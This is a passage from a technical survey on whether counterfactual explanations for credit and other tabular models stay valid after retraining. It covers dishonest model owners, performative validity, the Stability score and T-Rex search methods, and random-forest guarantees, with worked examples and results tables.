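Linear models were more vulnerable than the wide networks to the worst deletions but slightly more robust to random ones. Their geometry probably explains the first finding. In a linear model, the closest counterfactuals all lie on one flat boundary, so a slight shift of that boundary can push nearly all of them below the threshold together. If this is the cause, many of them fail by very little and a modest margin would protect them, though no margin can protect counterfactuals against the cone model.

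Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) use this difference in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...* to generate counterfactuals that provably survive the worst deletion requests, at a bounded cost, for linear models and some classes of non-linear ones. According to Jiang and colleagues, the method estimates the effect of leaving out $k$ records and looks for counterfactuals with higher scores. The guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem, because deleting a few records can produce only a limited set of models, which excludes the cone model. Pawelczyk suggests that a lender could leave the most influential records out of training, which reduced the chance of failure by up to six percentage points in initial tests. Pawelczyk also conjectures that training with differential privacy would help, because it limits how much any single record can affect the model.

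When someone chooses deletions for the harm they do, the change is targeted, though at many counterfactuals at once. If the same customers asked for erasure for their own reasons, the lender would have the same model and the same counterfactuals would fail, so the worst-case search is useful even when nobody is attacking.

### Models trained to mislead

The lender has more power than an outsider because it controls the training. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) tests how far a dishonest model owner could favour one group while still passing an audit that compares how much change counterfactuals require, on average, from each group.

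Most counterfactual searches start at the person's own data and improve step by step until no small step helps, so they can get stuck at a distant solution when a much closer one exists. Slack and colleagues exploited this by training a neural network together with a small fixed change to the inputs, called $\delta$. A search that starts from a person's real data ends far away for both groups, so the auditor sees equal treatment. If the model's owner first adds $\delta$ to the data of someone in the favoured group, the search ends much closer. In the paper's illustration, $\delta$ changes a man's age by half a year.

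To train such a network, the owner has to know how each parameter affects the search's result. Slack and colleagues derived a formula for this effect that treats the search as a black box and requires only that it ends where the objective is flat. They then trained networks against four search methods on data about crime in US communities and on German credit data.

The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as unmodified ones. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, and two of the eight networks were slightly more accurate. The effect was strongest on the crime data with a Wachter-style search. There, the average cost was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the favoured one, which would look fair to an auditor, but adding $\delta$ reduced the favoured group's cost by a factor of about 20, to 1.8. In the other combinations, adding $\delta$ reduced the cost of counterfactuals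 by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5.

As a defence, Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point of the search. This reduced the advantage on the crime data from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also weakened the manipulation.

In this experiment, the owner manipulates the model before giving any advice. The counterfactuals are valid for that model and no later update invalidates them, so this is not targeted model change in the strict sense. The experiment still bears on whether the theorem's model is only a mathematical curiosity, because it shows that ordinary gradient-based training can shape a network around its counterfactuals while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Invalidating advice already given looks easier, because the point $x'$ is known and fixed. The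 owner could add $x'$ to the training data with the refused label and a large weight, without having to predict where a counterfactual search will end.

### When people follow the advice

An update can also depend on the lender's advice without an attacker, because people who follow the advice end up in the next training set. Whether this harms the advice depends mainly on whether they really became better borrowers.

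Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated the process over 50 rounds. In each round they gave counterfactuals to 5% of the people the model currently refused. Everyone followed the advice exactly, and the simulation then treated them as truly qualified. Before the next round, the researchers continued training the model on the altered data for ten passes. Nobody new joined the population, so any change in the model came from the advice. They ran the simulation with logistic regression and neural networks, several counterfactual methods, and both artificial and real data.

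On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final models classified up to a quarter of individuals differently from the original models. Performance on a separate test set also fell. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the F-score, which balances wrong approvals against missed ones, fell by more than ten percentage points on average. On the artificial data, methods that advised the smallest changes tended to shift the model more, because they placed many supposedly qualified people right at the decision boundary. Requiring a higher score before accepting a counterfactual reduced the effect.

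Because the simulation counted everyone who followed the advice as qualified, the decision boundary moved towards the refused class, and later counterfactuals required smaller changes. Advice from an earlier round would therefore usually remain valid for the applicant, although Altmeyer and colleagues did not test this. The lender would bear the cost, because it would approve people who are less likely to repay.

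König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, drop the assumption that following the advice makes people qualified. In their example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs. In past data, good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A rejected applicant could take a degree, which teaches programming, or run a tool that fakes daily GitHub activity. If many people choose the tool, activity stops predicting skill. The retrained model no longer uses it, so the advice to increase it stops working.

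The loan example shows how the numbers work. Suppose that each score equals the true chance of repayment. The applicant starts at 0.45, and the lender's advice takes her to a profile that scores 0.55. She reaches it by opening dummy credit-card accounts, which leave her chance of repayment at 0.45. If a share $s$ of the people with that profile got there in the same way, the repayment rate among all of them is

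$$0.55(1-s) + 0.45s.$$

A model that learns this rate will refuse them once $s$ exceeds one half. If the lender had advised the smallest possible change, with a score of exactly 0.5, the rate would fall below 0.5 as soon as anyone followed the advice. Under Altmeyer and colleagues' assumption, the 0.45 becomes 1, so the rate can only rise.

König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the best possible model trained on the new data also approves everyone whose advice was enough for the original model to approve them, whatever the mixture of people who followed the advice and people who did not. They prove that a method is performatively valid if the recommended action gives no further information about a person's qualification once her new features are known. In that case, the best prediction from those features stays the same. The condition can fail when the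 advice changes an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or when such effects merely influence which advice a person gets.

In their experiments, standard counterfactuals often failed this test, and so did a method that accounts for causal links between features but is designed only to change the prediction. Advice designed to make people more qualified remained valid in a wide range of settings. But finding such advice requires knowledge of what causes repayment or skill, which a lender may not have. A lender that simulates this kind of retraining must also make an assumption about how the advice affects repayment, and that assumption can determine whether the advice appears to survive.

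Such feedback is not strictly targeted change. It isn't natural change either when the average score at the recommended profile moves away from the base model's score, because that breaks the centring condition.

Another approach is to look for a stable model, one that stays the same when it is retrained on the people who followed its advice. Their counterfactuals then remain valid. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study linear scoring models whose owner recommends the action that best balances a higher score against the effort required. Their algorithm predicts how people would respond to the current model, including any change in their true outcomes, then retrains on the result and repeats. They prove that, with enough data, this comes close to a stable model if people's responses are weak enough, which requires that acting on the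 advice take enough effort. The proof assumes that the owner knows how changing one feature affects the others and the outcome. It also covers only the shift that the advice causes, so a recession or a poisoned dataset could still make the advice fail.

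## The Stability measure and its guarantee under natural change

A lender gives its advice before it retrains, so it can query only the base model. Hamman and colleagues proposed a score called Stability that the lender can compute from that model. They proved that, under natural change, a counterfactual with high enough Stability will probably remain valid after retraining. The version they proved this for is too strict to use on real credit data, so their algorithms use a looser one. The looser version has no such proof, but it performed well when they retrained the models.

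### How Stability scores a counterfactual

Draw $k$ random points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on the counterfactual $x'$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. The Stability of $x'$ is

$$R_{k,\sigma^2}(x',m)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i)-\gamma\,\|x'-x_i\|\bigr).$$

The constant $\gamma$ comes from the definition of natural change, where it limits the steepness of the base model and of every possible changed model. Stability is the average score of points sampled near the counterfactual, minus a penalty of $\gamma$ times their average distance from it.

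The penalty accounts for the score a changed model might give $x'$ itself. Suppose a changed model gives a score of 0.6 to a point 0.1 away from $x'$. If $\gamma = 1$, the score can fall by at most 0.1 over that distance, so the model must give $x'$ at least 0.5.

In the loan example, suppose that income is the only feature, that a changed model's score can change by at most 0.05 per £1,000, and that the sampled incomes have a mean of £60,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000. The base model's score rises linearly with income, so the sampled incomes score about 0.55 on average. Their average distance from £60,000 is about £800, so the penalty is 0.04 and the Stability is 0.55 − 0.04 = 0.51. At £55,000, the same calculation gives 0.46.

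### The theorem and its proof

Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be the random sampled points, and let

$$Z=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(X_i)-M(X_i)\bigr)$$

be the amount by which the changed model scores them lower, on average, than the base model does. Besides natural change, the theorem needs a side assumption: for every possible changed model,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid M]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr|<\epsilon'.$$

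Centring makes $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ zero, so the assumption limits the average gap between $M$ and $m$ in the neighbourhood of $x'$. A changed model may score some nearby points much lower, as long as the gap stays below $\epsilon'$ on average.

For any slack $\epsilon > 2\epsilon'$, the theorem then limits the chance that the changed model's score at $x'$ falls more than $\epsilon$ below Stability. That chance is at most

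$$q=\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{8}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma\,(\gamma+\gamma_m)}\right)^{2}\right),$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of the base model. The probability is over both the changed model and the sampled points. If Stability minus the slack is at least 0.5, the counterfactual survives with probability at least $1-q$.

The proof begins with the Lipschitz condition. No changed model is steeper than $\gamma$, so $M(x') \ge M(X_i)-\gamma\|x'-X_i\|$ for every sampled point. Averaging over the points gives

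$$M(x')\ \ge\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(M(X_i)-\gamma\|x'-X_i\|\bigr)\ =\ R_{k,\sigma^2}(x',m)-Z.$$

The changed model's score can therefore fall more than $\epsilon$ below Stability only if $Z$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

To show that this is unlikely, fix one changed model. The difference $m-M$ can change by at most $\gamma_m+\gamma$ per unit of distance. Because $Z$ averages this difference over $k$ points, moving the points affects it less. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $Z$ has a Lipschitz constant of $(\gamma_m+\gamma)/\sqrt{k}$ as a function of all the sampled coordinates together. The Gaussian concentration inequality, a standard result, limits how often such a function strays from its mean. For any $t>0$ it gives

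$$\Pr\bigl(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z\mid M]\ge t \mid M\bigr)\le\exp\!\left(\frac{-kt^2}{2(\gamma_m+\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

By the side assumption, the mean of $Z$ for this model is below $\epsilon'$, so $Z$ must exceed its mean by more than $\epsilon-\epsilon'$, which is more than $\epsilon/2$, to reach $\epsilon$. Setting $t=\epsilon/2$ changes the 2 in the denominator to the theorem's 8. The same bound holds for every possible changed model, so it also holds when the model is random.

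The exponential term covers the risk of drawing an unlucky sample of points. The side assumption excludes models that score the neighbourhood much lower on average. The proof never uses the condition that changed models vary little on realistic inputs.

### Why the guarantee fails on 40 features

In their experiments, Hamman and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and used $k=1000$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$. If both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the slack is 0.1, the failure bound $q$ is

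$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-1000\times 0.1^2}{8\times 2^2\times 0.01}\right)=e^{-31.25},$$

or about 3 in $10^{14}$.

The distance penalty undoes this, because a Gaussian point in $d$ dimensions is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, which is 0.63 for the 40 features of the HELOC credit data. Even if every sampled point scored a perfect 1, Stability would be only 0.37. After subtracting the slack, the theorem would guarantee a score of only 0.27, which is below 0.5, so no counterfactual can qualify, however deep inside the approved region it lies. With the same settings, perfect scores are enough only if there are 16 features or fewer.

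A smaller $\gamma$ would help, but it would have to be about 0.63 or less. With a $\gamma$ that small, a point with a score of 1 is at least 0.79 from the decision boundary, so following the advice would require a large change to the input. Sampling closer to $x'$ also reduces the penalty. With $\sigma=0.01$ the penalty falls to 0.063 and the failure bound shrinks further, but the side assumption then covers such a small neighbourhood that it comes close to assuming that the counterfactual survives.

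In the 2024 version, Hamman and colleagues offer a guarantee without the side assumption. They assume instead that the variance of the changed models' scores, averaged over the neighbourhood, is at most $\alpha$. With $q$ as before, the guaranteed probability becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon^2}\right)(1-q).$$

With $\alpha=0.0025$ and a slack of 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 75%. Nearly all of the remaining 25% comes from the chance of an unlucky model, which more sampling around $x'$ cannot reduce. The distance penalty also remains, so a counterfactual with 40 features still cannot qualify. Cantelli's inequality has no such penalty. If the variance at a realistic counterfactual is 0.0025 and the base model scores it at 0.6, the inequality limits the chance of failure to 20%.

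### The relaxed score

Hamman and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with differences that the lender can observe:

$$\hat R_{k,\sigma^2}(x',m)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i)-|m(x')-m(x_i)|\bigr).$$

This relaxed score requires only the outputs of the base model, but it lacks the guarantee of the original. An observed difference is never larger than the penalty it replaces, because the base model also obeys the limit $\gamma$. The relaxed score is therefore never lower than Stability, so a high value doesn't show that Stability is high. At £60,000 in the loan example, the relaxed score is about 0.54 and Stability is 0.51.

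A little algebra gives an equivalent form:

$$\hat R_{k,\sigma^2}(x',m)=m(x')-\frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\bigl(0,\;m(x')-m(x_i)\bigr).$$

The relaxed score is the counterfactual's own score, $m(x')$, minus twice the average amount by which its neighbours score below it. Neighbours that score higher than $x'$ count as zero in this average, so the relaxed score can never exceed $m(x')$.

The idea comes from Dutta and colleagues' work on tree ensembles, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their method, RobX, takes the average score of nearby points and subtracts the standard deviation. Low variability is useful only when the average is high, since the scores around a point deep inside the refused region can vary just as little. RobX transferred most consistently in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark.

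Another option is to keep the distance penalty but estimate $\gamma$ from the sample, as the largest ratio of score difference to distance. With 40 features, the sampled points are all at roughly the same distance from $x'$, so the penalty is close to the largest observed difference. The relaxed score uses the average difference instead. Hamman and colleagues got similar experimental results with both. In 2024 they proved that the number of points needed for an accurate estimate grows quickly with the number of features. They also warned that such estimates tend to be too low, because a sample can miss a small steep region. Even with more points, sampling $m$ shows only how steep $m$ is, while the theorem requires a limit on the steepness of models that do not exist yet.

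The relaxed formula does have a guarantee in another setting. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, applied it to language models fine-tuned to classify rows of a table. They assume that the fine-tuned models are centred on a target model, and they bound the target's score rather than that of the next fine-tuned model. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\exp(-k\epsilon^2/32)$ for $k$ sampled points, provided that the slack $\epsilon$ exceeds a quantity they cannot compute directly. With the 30 points used in their experiments and a slack of 0.1, the guaranteed probability is less than 1%. Reaching 95% would take about 9,600 points.

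The score was still informative in practice. For models fine-tuned on 128 examples of census data, it had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how often 40 such models disagreed about a person, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence alone. But on German Credit, confidence did slightly better, with 0.57 against 0.54. These tests concerned predictions for existing records, not counterfactuals.

A lender could measure how much the score varies across models instead of across nearby inputs. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters. They look for counterfactuals whose score has a high average and a low variance over that distribution. If an update moves the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $D$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions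 are, the average score falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. In one example on breast cancer data, the training data grew from 95% to 96% of the records and $D$ was 0.00033. The bound guaranteed a score of at least 0.972, and the actual score was 0.998. A counterfactual that starts at 0.95 stays above 0.5 as long as $D$ is below about 0.10. But the lender learns $D$ only after the update, so it must guess $D$ when it gives the advice.

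### Finding counterfactuals that pass

Hamman and colleagues turn the relaxed score into a test that a counterfactual passes if $\hat R_{k,\sigma^2}(x',m)\ge\tau$. The lender chooses the threshold $\tau$. They build two search methods around this test and name them T-Rex, for "Theoretically Robust EXplanations".

T-Rex:I, the iterative version, improves a counterfactual from any other method:

1. Generate a counterfactual, for instance the closest one.
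2. Sample $k$ points around it and compute the relaxed score.
3. If the score is at least $\tau$, stop and return the counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, compute the direction in which a small change to the counterfactual would raise the relaxed score fastest, and move a short way in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the counterfactual passes or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

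The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the search. The search doesn't measure how large a change its advice requires. It keeps that change small only by starting from advice that requires a small change and stopping as soon as the test is passed. If the search runs out of steps, it returns its latest point even though that point has not passed. It also treats every feature as continuous, so it could propose a fractional value for a yes/no feature.

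T-Rex:NN, the nearest-neighbour version, considers only real records, so any advice it gives describes someone in the data. It takes the $K$ model-approved records closest to the applicant and tests them in order of distance. It returns the first that passes, or reports that none did. The 2024 paper adds T-Rex:Hybrid, which searches the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder for a point that balances approval, distance from the applicant and the relaxed score.

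### What happened when the models were retrained

Hamman and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. For each dataset, they trained a base model, generated counterfactuals for refused cases and then trained 50 new models. In one set of runs, they changed only the random seed. In the other, they changed the seed and left out a random 1% of the training data, so those runs do not isolate the effect of the missing records.

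They compared T-Rex:I with two earlier methods. Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), from Black and colleagues, also starts from an existing counterfactual. It was designed to find a nearby point with a high score and a small local Lipschitz constant, but optimizing that constant directly is slow. SNS therefore looks for the point $x'$ within a set radius that maximizes

$$\int_0^1 m(t x')\,dt,$$

the average score along the straight line from the origin to $x'$. In practice it uses ten points on the line. A high average means that the score is already high well before the line reaches $x'$, which makes a sudden rise near $x'$ less likely.

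The other method is ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), the worst-case search by Upadhyay and colleagues. Kostrzewa and Zięba explain that, for neural networks, ROAR works on a linear approximation of the model near the applicant.

The results below are for counterfactuals that minimize straight-line distance. CTG is a dataset of fetal heart recordings, and its desired class is "healthy". Realism is the average local outlier factor, which is +1 for a point that fits in with its neighbours in the data and −1 for an outlier. The last two columns give the percentage of counterfactuals that survived.

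| Dataset | Method | Cost | Realism | New seed | 1% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Closest | 0.11 | 0.75 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| | T-Rex:I | 0.29 | 0.68 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| | SNS | 0.31 | 0.64 | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| | ROAR | 1.91 | 0.43 | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| | Nearest approved record | 0.56 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| | T-Rex:NN | 0.77 | 0.92 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| German Credit | Closest | 0.48 | 0.81 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
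| | T-Rex:I | 1.20 | 0.75 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| | SNS | 1.44 | 0.68 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| | ROAR | 6.81 | 0.58 | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| | Nearest approved record | 2.50 | 1.00 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| | T-Rex:NN | 3.04 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| CTG | Closest | 0.08 | 1.00 | 19.7% | 14.1% |
| | T-Rex:I | 0.42 | 0.94 | 100% | 99.7% |
| | SNS | 1.07 | −1.00 | 100% | 99.3% |
| | ROAR | 1.35 | 0.59 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
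| | Nearest approved record | 0.15 | 1.00 | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| | T-Rex:NN | 1.00 | −0.33 | 100% | 100% |

On HELOC, only 13.5% of the closest counterfactuals survived when the model was retrained with a new seed. T-Rex:I raised this to 98.5%, while the average cost rose from 0.11 to 0.29. It also raised survival from 50.0% to 98.2% on the Adult census data and from 21.1% to 96.8% on Taiwanese Credit. Hamman and colleagues chose $\tau$ to give high validity, so these figures show how much the cost metric rises when validity is high. They do not show whether a threshold chosen in advance would predict how many counterfactuals survive.

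The next table gives the same results for counterfactuals that minimize the sum of the changes to each feature.

| Dataset | Method | Cost | Realism | New seed | 1% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Closest | 0.40 | 0.49 | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| | T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 0.38 | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| | SNS | 1.20 | 0.30 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| | ROAR | 1.69 | 0.41 | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| | Nearest approved record | 1.91 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
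| | T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 0.92 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| German Credit | Closest | 1.42 | 0.77 | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| | T-Rex:I | 4.81 | 0.72 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| | SNS | 5.71 | 0.67 | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| | ROAR | 7.63 | 0.54 | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| | Nearest approved record | 7.05 | 1.00 | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| | T-Rex:NN | 10.13 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| CTG | Closest | 0.21 | 0.94 | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| | T-Rex:I | 1.11 | 0.83 | 100% | 98.8% |
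| | SNS | 3.34 | −1.00 | 100% | 98.2% |
| | ROAR | 3.68 | 0.64 | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| | Nearest approved record | 0.39 | 1.00 | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| | T-Rex:NN | 2.22 | −0.33 | 100% | 100% |

Advice that matches a real record is not necessarily robust. On HELOC, the nearest approved record stayed approved after only about half of the retrainings, presumably because it often lies near the boundary. T-Rex:NN skips such records, and its answers stayed approved 84% of the time, but their straight-line distance from the original input was more than twice that of T-Rex:I's answers. On CTG, its average realism was −0.33 even though every answer was a real record, so the records that passed the test were mostly unusual. Hamman and colleagues regard CTG as an exception.

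T-Rex:I and SNS were within two percentage points of each other on validity throughout. T-Rex:I had a lower cost in every comparison, but the size of this advantage is uncertain. Black and colleagues had earlier run SNS on the same datasets, with 100 retrained networks for each kind of change. Starting from the closest counterfactuals by straight-line distance, SNS reduced the failure rate after a new seed from 61% to zero on HELOC and from 56% to 6% on German Credit. It also eliminated failures on CTG, at an average cost of 0.21, which is a fifth of what Hamman and colleagues report for SNS and half of what they report for T-Rex:I. On HELOC, by contrast, the cost of SNS was higher in the original tests (1.71) than in the later ones (0.31). The closest counterfactuals cost about the same in both papers on CTG and HELOC, so the two teams probably configured the SNS search differently. A fair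 ranking by cost would require tuning both methods in the same way.

ROAR's counterfactuals were the farthest from the original inputs on German Credit and CTG, except in one case where T-Rex:NN's were farther, and they remained valid less often than T-Rex:I's in every comparison. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) also compares SNS with ROAR, using ten models trained with different seeds or with different data removed. Across three datasets, average validity on the other models ranged from 80% to 100% for SNS and from 44% to 95% for ROAR. ROAR's low results are consistent with its design, which covers bounded parameter changes to a linear approximation rather than retraining from scratch.

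### Whether the neighbours' scores matter

To find out which part of the relaxed score helps counterfactuals survive retraining, Hamman and colleagues ran the search on German Credit with three different tests. The first required the counterfactual's own score to reach $\tau$, the second required the average score of the sampled points to reach it, and the third used the full relaxed score. The table gives survival after retraining with a new seed and the straight-line distance from the original input to the counterfactual.

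| $\tau$ | Own score | Average of nearby scores | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.6% at cost 0.54 | 37.3% at 0.57 | 52.0% at 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 38.9% at 0.56 | 43.0% at 0.58 | 61.7% at 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 42.8% at 0.63 | 51.8% at 0.67 | 67.0% at 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 61.0% at 0.68 | 73.3% at 0.74 | 84.2% at 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 71.0% at 0.76 | 82.7% at 0.83 | 89.0% at 0.91 |

At any given threshold, the relaxed score gives the highest survival rate, but it is also the strictest test because it can never exceed the counterfactual's own score. Comparing results at similar cost is more informative, and the advantage mostly disappears in that comparison. At a cost of 0.68, the survival rate is 61.7% with the relaxed score and 61.0% with the counterfactual's own score. At 0.76, the own score does better, with 71.0% against 67.0%.

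The gap is wider when cost is the sum of the changes to each feature. Requiring an own score of 0.9 gives 79.5% survival at a cost of 2.24, while a relaxed score of 0.7 gives 72.6% at 2.90. On this dataset, a lender could get much of the benefit just by requiring a higher score from the base model. One dataset isn't enough to be sure, and neighbours may matter more where the boundary is more irregular.

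### The relaxed score under a targeted change

The relaxed score depends only on the base model, so it is the same whichever model replaces it. Suppose $m$ gives 0.8 to a counterfactual $x'$ with 20 features and to every point around it. The relaxed score is then 0.8, which would pass most thresholds. But the advice fails if $m$ is replaced with the cone model, which dips just below 0.5 at $x'$ and matches $m$ almost everywhere else.

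Sampling the new model around $x'$ would not reveal the dip either. The cone model differs from $m$ only within about 0.1 of the counterfactual, and with $\sigma=0.1$ the chance that a sampled point falls that close is about 2 in 10 billion. The average gap between the two models over the neighbourhood is therefore practically zero, and the cone model satisfies the theorem's side assumption. The theorem still holds because of the distance penalty. The cone has a slope of 4, so $\gamma$ must be at least 4, which lowers Stability to about −1, and at that value the theorem guarantees nothing. The relaxed score omits this penalty, so it does not protect against narrow dips.

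An attacker might not need an artificial model. On HELOC, an average of 98.5% of T-Rex:I's counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining with a new seed, so the average counterfactual failed under 0.75 of the 50 retrained models. As many as 75% of the counterfactuals could therefore have failed under at least one model, if none failed under more than one. A lender that wanted to refuse a particular applicant could train 50 models with different seeds and deploy any that rejected her.

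## Whether real retraining fits the definition of natural change

The Stability guarantee covers only natural model change, and the usual example of natural change is retraining with a new random seed. But the base model was also trained with a random seed. This makes it hard to satisfy the centring condition, which requires the retrained models' average score to equal the base model's score at every input.

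Suppose the lender trains $m$ and its replacement $M$ with the same procedure and data, changing only the random seed. Let $\bar m(x)$ be the average score of $x$ over all possible seeds. The replacement's expected score is $\bar m(x)$ regardless of which run the lender deployed first, so centring requires $m(x)=\bar m(x)$ everywhere. If this held for every possible base model, all seeds would produce the same scores.

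This is a mild problem for an input chosen in advance. One base model may score it too high and another too low, but the errors average to zero over many base models. The lender, however, finds a counterfactual by searching for a nearby point that $m$ approves, and this search is more likely to find a point where $m$ happens to give a higher score than other runs do.

### How the search selects lucky scores

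Suppose ten changes, such as earning more, borrowing less or repaying over a longer period, would each take the loan applicant the same effort. Averaged over all seeds, each change would give her a score of 0.46, so a typical model would refuse her whichever she made. In any one run, each change independently scores 0.04 above its average with probability 1/4, 0.04 below it with probability 1/4, and at its average otherwise.

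Any given change therefore reaches 0.50 in only a quarter of runs. But the chance that at least one of the ten changes reaches it under the base model is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, so the lender can nearly always recommend one to her. The recommended change scores 0.50 under the base model but only 0.46 on average under the next model, which approves her just 25% of the time. Centring would have predicted an average of 0.50.

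Statisticians call this regression to the mean, or the optimizer's curse when it follows from picking the best-looking option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it that carries over to counterfactuals if scores and errors are normally distributed. Let $c$ be the average score of the candidate changes, and let $h^2$ be the share of the variation in their base-model scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. The expected score of the chosen change under a new model is then

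$$c+h^2\,\bigl(m(x')-c\bigr).$$

With $c=0.42$ and $h^2=0.5$, advice that scores 0.50 under the base model should score 0.46 under the next one. With $h^2=0.9$ it should score 0.492, so the drop is small when seeds change little.

In a real search the candidates are all the points around the applicant. Each run's decision boundary has bulges in different places, and the closest counterfactual tends to lie where the base model's boundary bulges towards her. More features give the search more directions in which to find a bulge.

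High accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a model with a very low average error on past data but a large error on a rare kind of input, which an optimizer can exploit.

### Random forests, where the survival rate can be calculated

*Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) studies randomized ensembles, which combine many models trained independently with different random choices. In a random forest, each of $N$ decision trees votes for or against approval, and the forest approves anyone who gets at least half the votes.

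Let $p(x)$ be the probability that one newly trained tree approves $x$. Because the trees are independent, the number of approving votes in a new forest follows a binomial distribution, and the counterfactual survives with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(N,p(x'))\ge N/2\right].$$

This probability rises with $p(x')$. So for any failure rate $\alpha$ the lender will accept, there is a threshold $p^*$ such that the counterfactual survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$ whenever $p(x')\ge p^*$. For a 10% failure rate, $p^*$ is about 0.57 with 100 trees and 0.53 with 400.

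The closest counterfactual gets about half of the base forest's votes. If $p(x')$ were also one half, the counterfactual would survive 50% of the time for any odd $N$. When $N$ is even, ties are possible and count as approval, which raises the rate to 54% for 100 trees and 52% for 400.

Forel and colleagues compared such predictions with real forests. They held out five records, trained a forest on the rest, and used an exact method to find the closest counterfactuals. They then trained a second forest on the same data and checked which counterfactuals it also placed in the desired class. They repeated this 40 times per dataset with 100 trees per forest and 20 times with 400.

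| Dataset | Features | Survival, 100 trees | Survival, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 30 | 80% | 89% |
| Adult | 11 | 62% | 59% |
| Student Performance | 30 | 39% | 53% |
| German Credit | 9 | 35% | 47% |
| Online News | 47 | 32% | 49% |
| Credit Card Default | 14 | 27% | 39% |
| Spambase | 57 | 17% | 24% |

With 100 trees, survival was well below 54% on five of the eight datasets, as the selection effect would predict. A small shortfall in votes can cause this. If every Spambase counterfactual had the same $p(x')$, a survival rate of 17% would imply a value of about 0.45, meaning that about 45 trees in a new forest would vote for the advice instead of 50. The 400-tree result implies about 0.48. A larger forest has less random error for the search to exploit, but its vote share also varies less from run to run, so even a small shortfall usually leads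 to refusal.

The rates on COMPAS and Phishing are probably high because all their features are binary or whole numbers. The smallest possible change to such a feature may move the counterfactual well past the boundary. Forel and colleagues found that counterfactuals survived least often where many features, especially continuous ones, matter to the prediction, and all 57 Spambase features are continuous.

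Their remedy is to require a vote share of at least $p^*$ from the base forest instead of one half. This achieved the intended survival rate on every dataset except Spambase, usually with only a small increase in distance. For Spambase they had to add a further margin, because 100 trees give only a rough estimate of $p(x')$. Keeping counterfactuals close to the training data gave lower survival at a greater distance than raising the vote threshold did.

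RobX, the tree-ensemble method from Dutta and colleagues, also failed to give robust counterfactuals on Spambase in Forel and colleagues' tests, although it did best in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark. The results may differ because Forel and colleagues tried stability thresholds up to 0.7, while Kostrzewa and Zięba used thresholds between 0.74 and 1.00 and tested neural networks.

The threshold rule treats the base forest's votes as a fair sample of how new trees would vote, but the search picked $x'$ using those same votes. Forel and colleagues give a guarantee that allows for this when every learner in the ensemble approves a convex region, meaning that any point between two approved points is also approved. Trees with a single split have this property, but the deeper trees in the experiments generally do not. If all $N$ learners approve the counterfactual and all $k$ features are continuous,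 it fails to be robust with probability at most

$$\exp\left[k\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}+\alpha\right)-\tfrac{\alpha N}{2}\right].$$

To be 95% sure that advice has at least a 90% chance of surviving, a lender would need about 300 learners when there are five features and about 2,800 when there are 57. The extra learners offset the greater freedom that more features give the search to exploit errors.

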